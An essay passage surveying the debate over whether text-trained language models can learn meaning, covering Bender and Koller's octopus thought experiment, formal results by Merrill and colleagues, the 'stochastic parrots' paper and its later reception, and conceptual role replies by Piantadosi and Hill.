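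Harnad was inspired by Searle but was more hopeful. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, he criticized only programs that manipulate explicit symbols, and he thought that combining them with neural networks might solve the problem. Bender and Koller extended his criticism to neural networks that learn from text. Harnad has since come to a similar view, and in *Language Writ Large* (2024) he denies that ChatGPT understands, because it has no direct sensorimotor grounding. He admits, though, that he is surprised by how much it can do without any.

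### Two relations to learn

Bender and Koller define M as a relation that pairs expressions (e) with communicative intents (i). In one of their examples, borrowed from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The expression is those words, and the intent is that the person slip a hand inside their coat.

They also define a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional or "standing" meaning (s). "The window is open", for example, has a standing meaning that makes it true in some situations and false in others, regardless of who says it or why. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces the distinction between standing meaning and what a speaker means to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice. Bender and Koller require only that a standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way to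 check whether a sentence is true in a model of the world, and they don't choose between theories of what standing meanings are.

Communication uses both relations. A speaker with an intent i chooses an expression e whose standing meaning s suits it. The listener works out s from e, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker to get from s to i. Someone who hears "do a Napoleon" has to get from the name to the emperor, and then to his pose in the portraits. For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression means arriving at i.

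Their argument then runs as follows:

1. The training data of a language model contain only form.
2. M connects form to intents, and C connects it to standing meanings. Both connections lead to something outside language.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to determine M or C.
4. Therefore a system that learns only from form cannot learn M or C, and so cannot understand.

The first two steps follow more or less from the definitions, so the argument depends almost entirely on the third. Bender and Koller support that step mainly with thought experiments. They present their conclusion as a matter of principle, so it should hold for any model of any size.

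### An octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and type messages to each other using telegraphs and an underwater cable left by earlier visitors. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He starts out knowing no English and can't see either island, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B. Bender and Koller ask whether A would notice.

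At first, A might not notice that O has taken B's place. The islanders mostly exchange trivial news to pass the evenings, and replies to such messages only have to be sociable and coherent. Bender and Koller think O could write such replies, including sentences that B never used.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult. She sends detailed instructions and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he couldn't build the catapult even if he had the materials. But he may have noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered messages about nails and mangos with "Cool idea, great job!" He sends the same reply. A may accept it as sensible, but according to Bender and Koller, this is because she alone gives it meaning.

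Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. A stock reply would not help her, because a useful answer requires connecting the words with actual sticks and bears, and some creative thinking. Bender and Koller say O would fail at this point, if A survived long enough to notice.

Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and the answers included seven, six and ten. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. The broader claim was wrong. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an analysis of the paper and the discussion around it, reports that GPT-3 was already getting such sums right.

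Michael also explains why bad answers from GPT-2 are weak evidence about what it had learned. O spends years predicting B's replies and is then tested on producing them. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, many of which contain jokes, fiction and mistakes. People also often leave the obvious unstated, so "pigs fly" may be more common in print than "pigs walk". A model could have learned the facts about pigs and still continue the sentence with "fly".

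Another weakness of the bear story is that O is short of information as well as grounding. However long he listens, two people on islands without bears might never mention one. A person who had never heard of bears would also struggle to advise A. The text used to train language models, by contrast, includes a great deal about bears, sticks and how to make weapons. The intuition that O would fail may come partly from how little he has heard about the subject.

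### Java code and unlabelled photographs

Bender and Koller offer two narrower thought experiments that don't depend on giving good advice in an emergency.

In the first example, a language model learns from all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The meaning of a Java program is fairly simple. It is the function that takes the program's inputs to its outputs. The model sees only the code, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Somebody then asks it to execute a program and give the correct output.

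In the second, a model learns from English text and has a very large collection of photographs, but nothing links the two. Somebody shows it a picture and asks, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Or they tell it that Kim looked at the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and ask what is cute. The right answer to the question about Kim would be a region of the photograph.

Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and say it seems unfair to set them, because the training data lack what the tests require. Someone who knows what Java means can execute it, and someone who knows English can answer English questions about a picture.

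The two cases are less alike than they look. To answer the question about Kim, the model has to connect a word with part of an image, and it has never had any data about such connections. The output of a Java program, however, is usually more text. Whether a model could work out that output depends on how many clues other people's code contains about how programs behave, and the model's lack of a compiler doesn't settle that question.

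Bender and Koller also appeal to research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking families learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by interacting briefly with a Mandarin speaker, but not by watching Mandarin television or listening to Mandarin radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned the name of an object from a person who was paying attention to it with them, but not from a voice behind a screen.

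These findings count against the common claim that children learn a language just by listening. They are weaker evidence about learning from text. Television supplies pictures along with speech, which is more than form by Bender and Koller's standards, and it still didn't teach the Dutch children German. The children seem to have needed another person, but a machine that reads billions of sentences may learn differently from a toddler.

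### What counts as more than form

Bender and Koller make several exceptions, some of them large. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text paired with photographs or other perceptual information, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They say much the same about records of interaction, such as dialogues labeled with whether the speakers succeeded, or recordings of where a listener looked or how stressed they were.

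Reading-comprehension tests are another exception. So are pairs of texts with a label such as "entailed", because the label marks the second text as following from the first. Bender and Koller are less sure about "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"), the internet abbreviation that people put before a summary. Developers found that they could get a language model to produce a summary by adding "tl;dr" to the end of a text. One could say that the model had learned to find summaries without understanding anything, or that the developers supplied something beyond form when they declared what "tl;dr" would stand for.

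Unit tests, the short pieces of code that programmers write to check that other code works, are the exception that causes the most trouble for the argument. For example, the line `assertEquals(square(3), 9)` checks that the function "square", given 3, returns 9. GitHub is full of unit tests, so the collection in the Java thought experiment contains examples of inputs and outputs after all. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these. But they say that the learner's developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret unit tests, and that this would give it partial grounding.

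Michael doubts that the developer would have to do that. During ordinary training, a model that predicts the next token will sometimes have to predict what comes after `assertEquals(square(3),`, and the way to get that right is to work out the square of 3. Code also contains less obvious clues. For example, programmers nearly always look up list items by numbers within the list's length, which constrains what the arithmetic in the surrounding code can mean.

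Michael seems right about this, which is a problem for the third step of the argument, that form alone doesn't contain enough information to determine meaning. Unit tests are form, since they are strings of characters in a file, but they also carry information about what programs do, because the people who wrote them were running those programs. Michael cautions that programmers have habits about which cases they test, and a learner that sees only the code may be unable to separate those habits from the rules of Java.

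### "But there is so much text"

Bender and Koller discussed their thesis with colleagues for 18 months before publishing it, and they reply to the objections they heard most often. One was that models train on so much text that they must be able to learn meaning from it. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text makes no difference in principle, and that they had set no limit on how much the octopus could listen to or how much Java code a model could train on.

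The objector might then suggest that O could keep producing suitable replies indefinitely without learning what any of them mean. Bender and Koller say that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world. Such a system might do well on tests that don't demand perfection, but they don't think it would lead to human-like understanding.

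This reply works against a system that only memorises, but a learner that found general rules behind the text could answer endless new messages with finite knowledge. In the same way, a child who has learned to add can do sums that no one has ever set before, without memorising an infinite list. The third step of the argument denies that text contains enough evidence for such rules. The point about memorising assumes this, so it can't be used to support that step.

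Another objection was that the numbers inside a neural network might themselves be meanings. Researchers had found that these internal representations capture similarities between words, so that "mango" ends up near "coconut". Bender and Koller reply that similarity is only a weak reflection of meaning. The representations aren't standing meanings, because they have no interpretation that connects them with the world. They aren't communicative intents either, since they wouldn't enable anyone to build a coconut catapult. As for BERT's improved scores on tasks that involve meaning, they accept that it has probably learned something about meaning, in the way that grammar also reflects something about meaning. (They also concede that one development, accurate translation by systems that had learned each language separately, would seem to contradict their conclusion.)

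### Is it true by definition?

Michael reports that Bender has called it a "category error" to credit a system with meaning when it has seen only form. If that is the whole argument, the conclusion is safe but tells us little. If understanding "coconut" requires the ability to pick out a coconut, then a program that can take in only text doesn't understand the word, and the octopus thought experiment isn't needed to show this.

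However, Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and the octopus's test takes place entirely in writing. In the online discussion at the conference where they presented the paper, Koller said that unrestricted communication would eventually expose such a system. The prediction could turn out to be false, so it can't follow from a definition alone.

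The claim that the system would fail some test is still hard to refute, because a system that passes ten tests might fail the eleventh. In the same discussion, Bender said that the point was really what was missing from O's input, rather than whether O could fool A. Michael therefore treats the thought experiment as an illustration of the thesis, not a test of it. That is a fair reading of Bender and Koller's purpose, but if the test was never meant as evidence, readers need some other reason to accept the third step.

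The definition leaves open that a text-only system could learn meaning in some domains. Bender and Koller allow communicative intents to be about abstract things, and they describe arithmetic as an external world, though one that nobody can see or touch, into which a reader must interpret the words "three plus five". If a text-only system answered every sum correctly, whatever its length or wording, it would be hard to say what the system was missing about the sums. Coconuts are different, because someone can know many truths about them and still be unable to recognise one.

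### Learning what nobody shows you

Even if text never shows meanings directly, it might provide enough indirect evidence for a learner to infer them. Statisticians routinely make inferences of this kind. Suppose a diary records how many ice creams somebody ate each day but never mentions the weather. If the weather is either hot or cold, tends to stay the same from one day to the next, and affects how many ice creams the person eats, a hidden Markov model can sort the days into two groups using only the ice cream counts. The counts don't show that people call one group "hot", but a thermometer reading from a single day would be enough to label both groups.

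Michael uses hidden Markov models to make this point about language, though he notes that the method has a large advantage because it starts with the right assumptions about the kind of hidden pattern involved. He then imagines that O, the octopus, has read enough to place every colour word on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, without knowing what "light", "warm" or "saturated" means. One day O swims to the surface, and A shows him an example of each end of each scale. He can now apply "lavender" correctly, even though nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael asks when O learned the word, and thinks the only acceptable answer is "partly underwater, and partly on land".

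Bender agreed in the online discussion that the patterns in language contain a lot of information, and that someone with a "toe hold" could in principle use them to get a long way. If a few demonstrations plus a lot of text can produce a whole vocabulary of colours, then the text contributed most of what O needed. That leaves the narrower claim that text can't supply the toehold. How much this claim excludes depends on how big the toehold has to be, and the same question arises about the starting vocabulary of a dictionary. Michael thinks the toehold could plausibly be quite small. Some of it might come from general assumptions built into the learner, such as that texts tend to describe events in the order they happened.

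The toehold may also matter less for the octopus than it seems. O needs one to identify a coconut on a beach, but writing a helpful message about a catapult requires knowing that coconuts are heavy and hard, that ropes stretch and snap, and that a longer arm throws further. If he had worked out how these words relate to one another, he could tell A to use thicker rope without knowing what rope looks like. So the lack of a toehold doesn't explain why he would fail in conversation. To explain that, Bender and Koller would also have to show that text is a poor guide to the relations among words and facts, and they offer little argument for this.

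Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, published a reply in October 2020. An interview with him, Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, quotes his conclusion that "we have no reason to think that language models cannot" achieve understanding. He and five co-authors wrote in a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that it was by no means obvious that such models could ever understand language, but that they knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't. Potts doesn't need to show that text is enough, because Bender and Koller claimed an impossibility in principle and it is up to them to establish it.

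### What the mathematics shows

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) looked for a proof. They started from the unit tests but gave the learner something much more powerful, an "oracle" that truthfully reports whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle never reveals the value itself. The learner can make any finite number of queries about an expression before producing a representation of it. The representations must then be good enough to determine, in any given context, which expressions have the same value.

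Their first theorem shows that this is possible for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, such as simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals the given expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the list to represent the expression. For both "2+2" and "3+1", the first match is "4", so they get the same representation. The learner has correctly grouped the expressions by value without seeing a quantity of anything.

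The second theorem concerns languages in which the value of an expression can depend on its context, as with variables in a program or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with its own secret number m, which may be infinite. A program in one of these languages contains a finite number n and an expression that is true if n is less than m. The learner has to find out whether that expression always has the same value as "True".

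Suppose the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000, and the oracle answers "same" every time. If the secret number is infinite, the answer will always be "same", but if it is 1,001, the answer will change when n reaches 1,001. The learner can't tell these two languages apart. Wherever it stops asking, the same problem arises with a larger number, so no learner can succeed for the whole family.

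Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions in code don't necessarily give a system enough information to emulate understanding, which supports Bender and Koller's argument. They make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

The proof is correct, but the difficulty it identifies isn't specific to text. A second learner that could watch these programs run would face it too. When n is 1,000, it would see the expression come out true, which is what the oracle told the first learner. After any finite number of such demonstrations, it would be equally unable to tell whether the secret number is infinite. Both learners must draw a conclusion about infinitely many cases from a finite sample, and real-world examples don't remove that difficulty. The theorem also requires the learner to be perfect, though people understand English and still make mistakes.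 Merrill and colleagues note that for contexts up to a fixed size, a learner could find the secret number with fairly few questions.

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more optimistic result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not "John has at least three cats". Merrill and colleagues asked whether someone could discover such relations from the probabilities of texts alone.

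They begin with an unrealistically simple speaker, who chooses at random among the sentences that he believes. Suppose the only sentences are the three about John, who is equally likely to have one, two or three cats. If John has two, the speaker can choose between "at least one" and "at least two". If John has three, all three sentences are available. The chance that the speaker says "at least two" and then "at least one" is ⅓ × (¼ + ⅑), or about 12%, the same as the chance that he says "at least two" twice. But the chance that he says "at least two" and then "at least three" is only ⅓ × ⅑, or about 4%, because John must have three cats. In general, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability of the text that consists of x followed by y. Somebody who knew only these probabilities, and had no idea what a cat was, could work out which sentences entail which.

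Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore define "Gricean" speakers, who try to be informative but also brief. For these, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The right-hand side measures how readily a speaker repeats y instead of stopping, when repeating it would add nothing. If x entails y, then saying y after x adds nothing either, so the two ratios match.

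The formula works for an ideal model that knows every probability exactly. The researchers estimate that finding the probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training text, to test entailments between four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, so it might not need to count. But the formula depends on how often people say the same thing twice in a row, and because they rarely do, getting that probability wrong has little effect on a model's training loss. In an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible situations, even a simple model that looked only at short sequences separated entailments from other pairs better than chance.

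The proof assumes idealised speakers and gives no practical method for English, but it shows that text can contain enough signal to learn entailment without any direct signal. The ideal model gets no labels or pictures, yet it can recover entailments because the speakers chose their words with the truth in mind. Bender and Koller had counted the label "entailed" as going beyond form, but here raw text is enough to reconstruct it. Entailment is a relation between sentences, however, so a system could get every entailment about John's cats right and still be unable to find a cat in a photograph.

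## The stochastic parrots paper: readers supply the meaning

Less than a year after Bender and Koller published their argument, Bender used it again in the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell worked at Google, which reportedly fired them because it was alarmed by the paper's criticism of its technology. Much of the paper is about the money and energy that large models require, training datasets too big for anyone to document, and the biases that models learn from that data.

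"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" devotes only a few pages to understanding. It claims that machines' text isn't grounded in anything a speaker would have in mind, that readers imagine a speaker anyway, and that nobody is accountable for what the text says. Only the first claim depends on Bender and Koller's argument.

### High scores and short cuts

By 2021 language models were setting records on tests designed to measure language understanding. Google's BERT had done so well that when Bender and colleagues sampled papers from three leading conferences since 2018, about 26% cited it. They wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models achieve these results.

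Their first reason was that researchers had found models exploiting accidental clues in the test questions. Suppose most of the wrong answers in a test contain the word "not". A model can then score well by avoiding those answers, but its score will fall once somebody rewrites the test to remove the clue. Their second reason was Bender and Koller's argument that training text contains only form.

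The experiments show only that particular models took shortcuts on particular tests. To conclude that every language model must do so, Bender and colleagues need the 2020 argument, including its doubtful claim that form alone contains too little information about meaning.

They also borrowed a warning from the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who was thinking mainly of older models that predicted each word from the few before it. She argued that people who apply a language model to a task have three options. They can treat the task as recovering a message from a noisy signal, which rarely makes sense outside speech recognition. They can give up on theoretical insight and use the model as a convenient tool. Otherwise they must assume that a system's input adds no information about the meaning once you know its output, or I(input; meaning | output) = 0, where I measures how much information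 one thing gives about another.

A system can do a language task well while ignoring much of what matters to meaning. For example, a program can correctly transcribe a sarcastic "Oh, great" without registering the tone of voice that reverses its meaning. Bender and colleagues feared that researchers would go on beating benchmarks without learning anything about how to build a machine that understands. Their complaint was about wasted research, and users can't infer from it how often a system's answers are right.

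### Imagining a speaker

Bender and colleagues reproduce text that two other researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse, got from GPT-3 about a Russian mercenary group. It includes a long paragraph on the group's leader that gives him a year of birth, a seat in parliament, and battalion commands in Chechnya and Abkhazia. Older models, which usually looked at five words or fewer, couldn't have stayed on the subject for so long. The paragraph reads as if somebody had researched the man, and nothing in its style shows which details are true.

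Bender and colleagues call a language model's text only "seemingly coherent" because they think the reader supplies the coherence. People in conversation rely on shared knowledge and keep track of what the other person probably believes and wants. Readers do the same with writers they have never met. They form a rough idea of who wrote the text and what that person expected them to know, and they use that idea to fill in what the words leave out.

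For example, someone who finds "Out again, back by six" on the fridge door may conclude that a housemate has gone to buy milk. The note mentions neither milk nor a shop. If a program had printed the same words at random, the person would have reached the same conclusion.

Bender develops this in her 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence*. She says research in linguistics suggests that readers ask what the author must have been trying to convey by choosing those words, given everything they know about the author. To make sense of language, she writes, "we have to imagine a mind behind the text", whereas people commonly think of understanding as unpacking a meaning that the author packed into the words. Readers imagine this mind by reflex, so they also do it when no mind is there. She thinks chatbots encourage the habit by taking turns in a conversation and calling themselves "I".

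This claim about readers doesn't depend on what a model can learn from text, so someone who believes today's chatbots understand language could also accept it. The ELIZA effect is good evidence for the claim.

For the same reason, the point about readers can't show that a chatbot doesn't understand. Readers also imagine a mind behind a letter from a friend, and they are right. Bender and colleagues say that a reader's sense of having understood is an illusion if the other side of the exchange has no meaning, so they have to show separately that it has none. Their point about readers shows only that sensible-sounding text is poor evidence that its source understood anything.

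If a chatbot keeps answering checkable questions correctly, the reader's imagination doesn't explain its success. A generous reader can find sense in a vague reply about a coconut catapult, but can't make a wrong train time correct or a faulty program run.

### What the text is supposed to lack

Bender and colleagues write that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world, or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They say it couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine can't do so. They conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

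This is a short version of Bender and Koller's argument, and it has the same weakness. The inference is especially shaky for models of the world. A description of the training data doesn't settle whether the network itself contains such a model, because a learner can sometimes infer facts that its data don't include, as with the ice cream diary.

"Haphazardly" also gives the wrong impression. Bender was more exact in a published interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), where she explained that "stochastic" means randomised according to a probability distribution. If a model gives "tip" a probability of 0.7 and "coat" almost none, its choice is random only in the way a throw of a heavily loaded die is. Bender was responding to Costello, one of her interviewers, who had suggested that a parrot that produces new sentences isn't really parroting. She answered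 that a language model does parrot its training data, though not word for word.

In October 2026 the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) published a sentence-by-sentence reading of the passage. He accepts the point about intent. He thinks a language model has no message of its own to send, and that the intent behind its text belongs to the company that built it. He is more cautious about whether it has a model of the world. He would allow that it has a model of its own closed world, made up of patterns in how people speak, but he thinks this differs from knowing the state of our world. He grants that a chatbot may be more useful if it can check a live timetable and say whether a train has left, but he doesn't think this changes much about meaning, because the timetable also reaches the model as text.

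Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept. Companies use people's ratings to adjust what their models write, so he sees the text as the product of an industry that fits it to an imagined reader. This is a good objection, and it is stronger now than in 2021, when few models had been trained this way. He also raises and then answers an objection to the reason Bender and colleagues give. In much of the text on the web, people are sharing thoughts with an audience, so the training data did include that, at least on the surface. He replies that the data preserve people's words without the intent behind them, and he compares a model to a dog that can go to church but can't be Catholic.

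The comparison works if meaning something is like being Catholic, which takes more than attending church. Someone who thinks a learner can infer intents from how people use words will disagree that the two are alike. Salvaggio's reading clarifies the claim and in places narrows it, but it doesn't provide the missing argument that text is too poor a source.

### "Good morning"

Several of the harms that Bender and colleagues describe come from people reading intent into fluent text. In one case, which The Guardian reported in 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Machine translation had turned the post into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

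The post had a human author who meant something by it, unlike a chatbot's output. The software replaced his greeting with a threat, and people who relied on the translation thought he had made the threat. Bender and colleagues expect this kind of mistake to become harder to notice as language models improve. In a long passage, clumsy wording can warn readers that a translation has gone wrong, but a better model may make the same error in fluent prose.

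It is only one case, and the text was two words long, but it shows how somebody can be harmed when readers trust a fluent sentence. It doesn't show that machines can't understand language, because a human interpreter who understood Arabic well could also have misread the post or lied about it. The police needed somebody to check the translation against the original, and they would have needed the same check for a human translation.

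Another example is deliberate misuse. McGuffie and Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could easily fill a message board with such posts, so that a potential recruit would imagine many like-minded people behind the text and feel surrounded by them.

Bias can spread in a similar way. A model that has learned to write "woman doctor", as if doctors were normally men, will produce more such text. Readers then absorb the stereotype, and developers may collect the text to train later models. Bender and colleagues also warn that fluency may increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment, though they report no experiments on this. In passing, they describe generated text as "synthetic and therefore not credible", a much stronger claim than their account of readers supports.

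Their recommendations follow from the claim that readers supply the meaning. They warn that applications designed to believably imitate people carry a risk of extreme harm, and they ask whether developers could watermark generated text so that others could detect it.

### Who answers for the words

Bender and colleagues say that fluent synthetic text is risky because it can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. They say accountability includes responsibility for the truth of a statement and also helps determine what the words mean. A friend who writes "I'll pay you back on Friday" has made a promise, but if a program prints the same sentence and nobody has undertaken to pay, there is no promise, however well the program understands money.

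Accountability and understanding can each exist without the other. A bus company is accountable for its printed timetable, although the timetable understands nothing. Nobody is accountable for an anonymous leaflet, even if its author understands every word of it. The concern about accountability would therefore remain even if somebody proved that language models understand.

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues also use accountability to distinguish communicative intent from developers' ability to steer a language model towards a certain topic or style. One test they suggest is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

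Suppose an airline promises to honour whatever its chatbot tells passengers about refunds. The airline is now accountable, so by this test the chatbot's text might count as having communicative intent, even though the model hasn't changed. The test is useful for finding out whether passengers can hold anyone accountable, but it is a poor way to find out what is happening inside the machine.

The 2021 paper describes text for which no person or organisation is accountable. In her 2026 article, Bender writes instead that automated decisions make accountability harder to trace but "no less present". She takes four reasons for this difficulty from Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work: many people contribute to a software system, licences deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the computer because it is the nearest cause.

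Bender's example is Diella, an Albanian government chatbot. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions about public tenders, to avoid corruption. Bender argues that the government can automate these decisions if they are purely mechanical. But she thinks it far more likely that they require judgment, in which case the people elected to exercise it are avoiding their duty.

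Her later version is better, because every system has people who built it, bought it and chose to act on its output. Salvaggio makes a similar point in his Cybernetic Forests glossary, *A Critical Vocabulary FOR Artificial Intelligence*. He uses "system from nowhere" for talk that invites people to imagine AI without the people who make it work.

### How a metaphor became an insult

When Bender and her co-authors wrote the paper in late 2020, they felt they were on "thin ice" with the parrot passage, because few people were using language models to generate text. Most models were parts of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for instance, a language model ranked the possible transcripts by how closely they resembled its training text, but the information came from the speaker. The authors were warning about what would happen if people began to publish generated text.

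On 4 December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender thinks he was trying to defuse a description that undermined his company's claims. She answers that people always experience the form of language together with its meaning, while a language model's training data are just sequences of letters. Altman's joke raises the serious question of whether a system that predicts words can also understand them. The difference Bender describes between people and text-only models is real, but it doesn't show that such a system can't.

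The phrase spread quickly. The American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM" (large language model), and by 2025 the paper had more than 8,000 citations. In the 2025 interview, conducted in October 2024, Bender was mostly pleased with how the metaphor had fared but had some regrets. She now prefers to link it to the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, rather than to the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. She also dislikes how AI enthusiasts took the phrase as an insult to the technology and then used it to insult other people. She considers it a plain description of a language model but dehumanising when applied to a person.

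Bender also used the metaphor to give practical advice. She titled a November 2024 lecture *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024). In the interview, she said that a language model always works by choosing a likely next word, and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance".

She is right that predicting the next word isn't the same as aiming at the truth. But "by chance" is misleading for current chatbots, because training a model on problems with checkable answers selects for correctness and so makes it right more often.

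### The phrase in 2026

In June 2026 Bender discussed the paper again with Gwendolyn Rak of IEEE Spectrum. According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said that the phrase referred to large language models that generate synthetic text, never to all AI, and that she hadn't meant it as an insult.

Bender's criticism of AI has become broader and firmer. In 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. In a 2026 article, Bender cites the book when she describes AI as a "parlor trick" that works in several ways. She argues that fluent text gives people the impression of a thinking machine, and that companies can then sell plausible imitations of language in many fields as products that are nearly ready. Companies also call unrelated technologies "AI", which lets those technologies gain credibility from chatbots.

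Bender has also drawn advice for writers from the claim that readers supply the meaning. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and treating the people, not the systems, as the ones who act. In an August post, Bender (2026) urged readers to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. Gebru has moved in a similar direction. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, presents her as a critic of technology executives and of the environmental damage from data centres, which she says aren't really necessary. These positions need separate political and economic arguments, since a machine that understood language could still use too much electricity.

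Other defenders want to keep the metaphor but use it more carefully. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, criticise people who use it merely to counter hype, and people who soften their objections whenever the models improve. They are concerned with "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", rather than whether language models work. They think the metaphor can specify what people lose when they hand over their thinking, if it is used with "mechanistic precision". A better model would not refute this criticism, but the metaphor also no longer predicts that the next model will fail.

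Opponents think language models have improved so much that the phrase no longer describes them. In 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a public event held by the Computer History Museum. Bubeck was lead author on a 2023 paper that claimed to find "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in a language model.

The argument that the phrase is out of date starts with its definition. "Stitching together sequences" is a poor description of a network that computes its prediction from thousands of words of context, using internal representations that it developed in training. The description fits a program that looks up which word most often followed the last four. GPT-3 could already pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Since then, systems built on language models have solved research problems in mathematics, which a system that only recombined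 familiar phrases could hardly have done.

Bender and colleagues knew, and say in their paper, that the newer networks differed from the old look-up models. Their defenders can also say that "without any reference to meaning" was never a prediction about test scores. If meaning requires an intent to communicate, or a speaker who can be held to their words, then no proof or exam result will show that a machine has it. But then the phrase gives no reason to expect wrong answers. If it does predict poor performance, the opponents are right that it is out of date.

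Salvaggio's own definition avoids much of this dispute. He defines a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and operates without accountability. Researchers can argue about whether a model has intention, but making it more capable won't make anyone accountable for what it writes. Accountability depends on the companies that sell these systems, the people who use them, and the law.

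## The case that language models do have meaning

Language technology researchers are divided over Bender and Koller's conclusion. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed them in 2022, and roughly half thought that a model trained only on text could gain some real understanding of language, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Some defenders of this view claim only that a model's words refer to things in the world, while others claim that chatbots have beliefs and desires.

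### What a postage stamp is for

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill of DeepMind argue that picking out the things a word refers to is a smaller part of meaning than it seems. One of their examples is the term "postage stamp". If they are right, the fact that Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't pick out a coconut on a beach doesn't prove that he doesn't know what "coconut" means.

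Most people can picture a typical stamp, but nothing in the picture is essential. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large packages. Some real stamps are just barcodes. People can tell that these would count as stamps without having gone through all the possibilities in advance. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that people know the role a stamp plays. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The meaning depends on other concepts, such as payment and delivery, and it changes when they do. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people didn't have to learn separately that they could buy stamps with them.

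Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. It works well for terms that have nothing to point at, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine". It also suits physics, where F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and students can think about the equation without knowing what a force ultimately is.

A model that had only read about stamps could know most of this role. It could learn from post office rules and shop websites that a stamp shows that somebody has paid, that a heavier letter needs more postage, and that a used stamp can't be used again. If asked about glass stamps, it could work out that they might crack in a sorting machine. It couldn't find a stamp in a drawer, and it wouldn't know from experience how the glue tastes. Piantadosi and Hill would count these as missing parts of the role. They compare the octopus to people who don't know that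 water is H₂O. These people can't identify water by its composition, but the word still means something to them, and learning the chemistry adds to that meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill think a model can recover conceptual roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a 1980 result showing that physicists can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of one. Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein's parts correctly around the place where one belongs.

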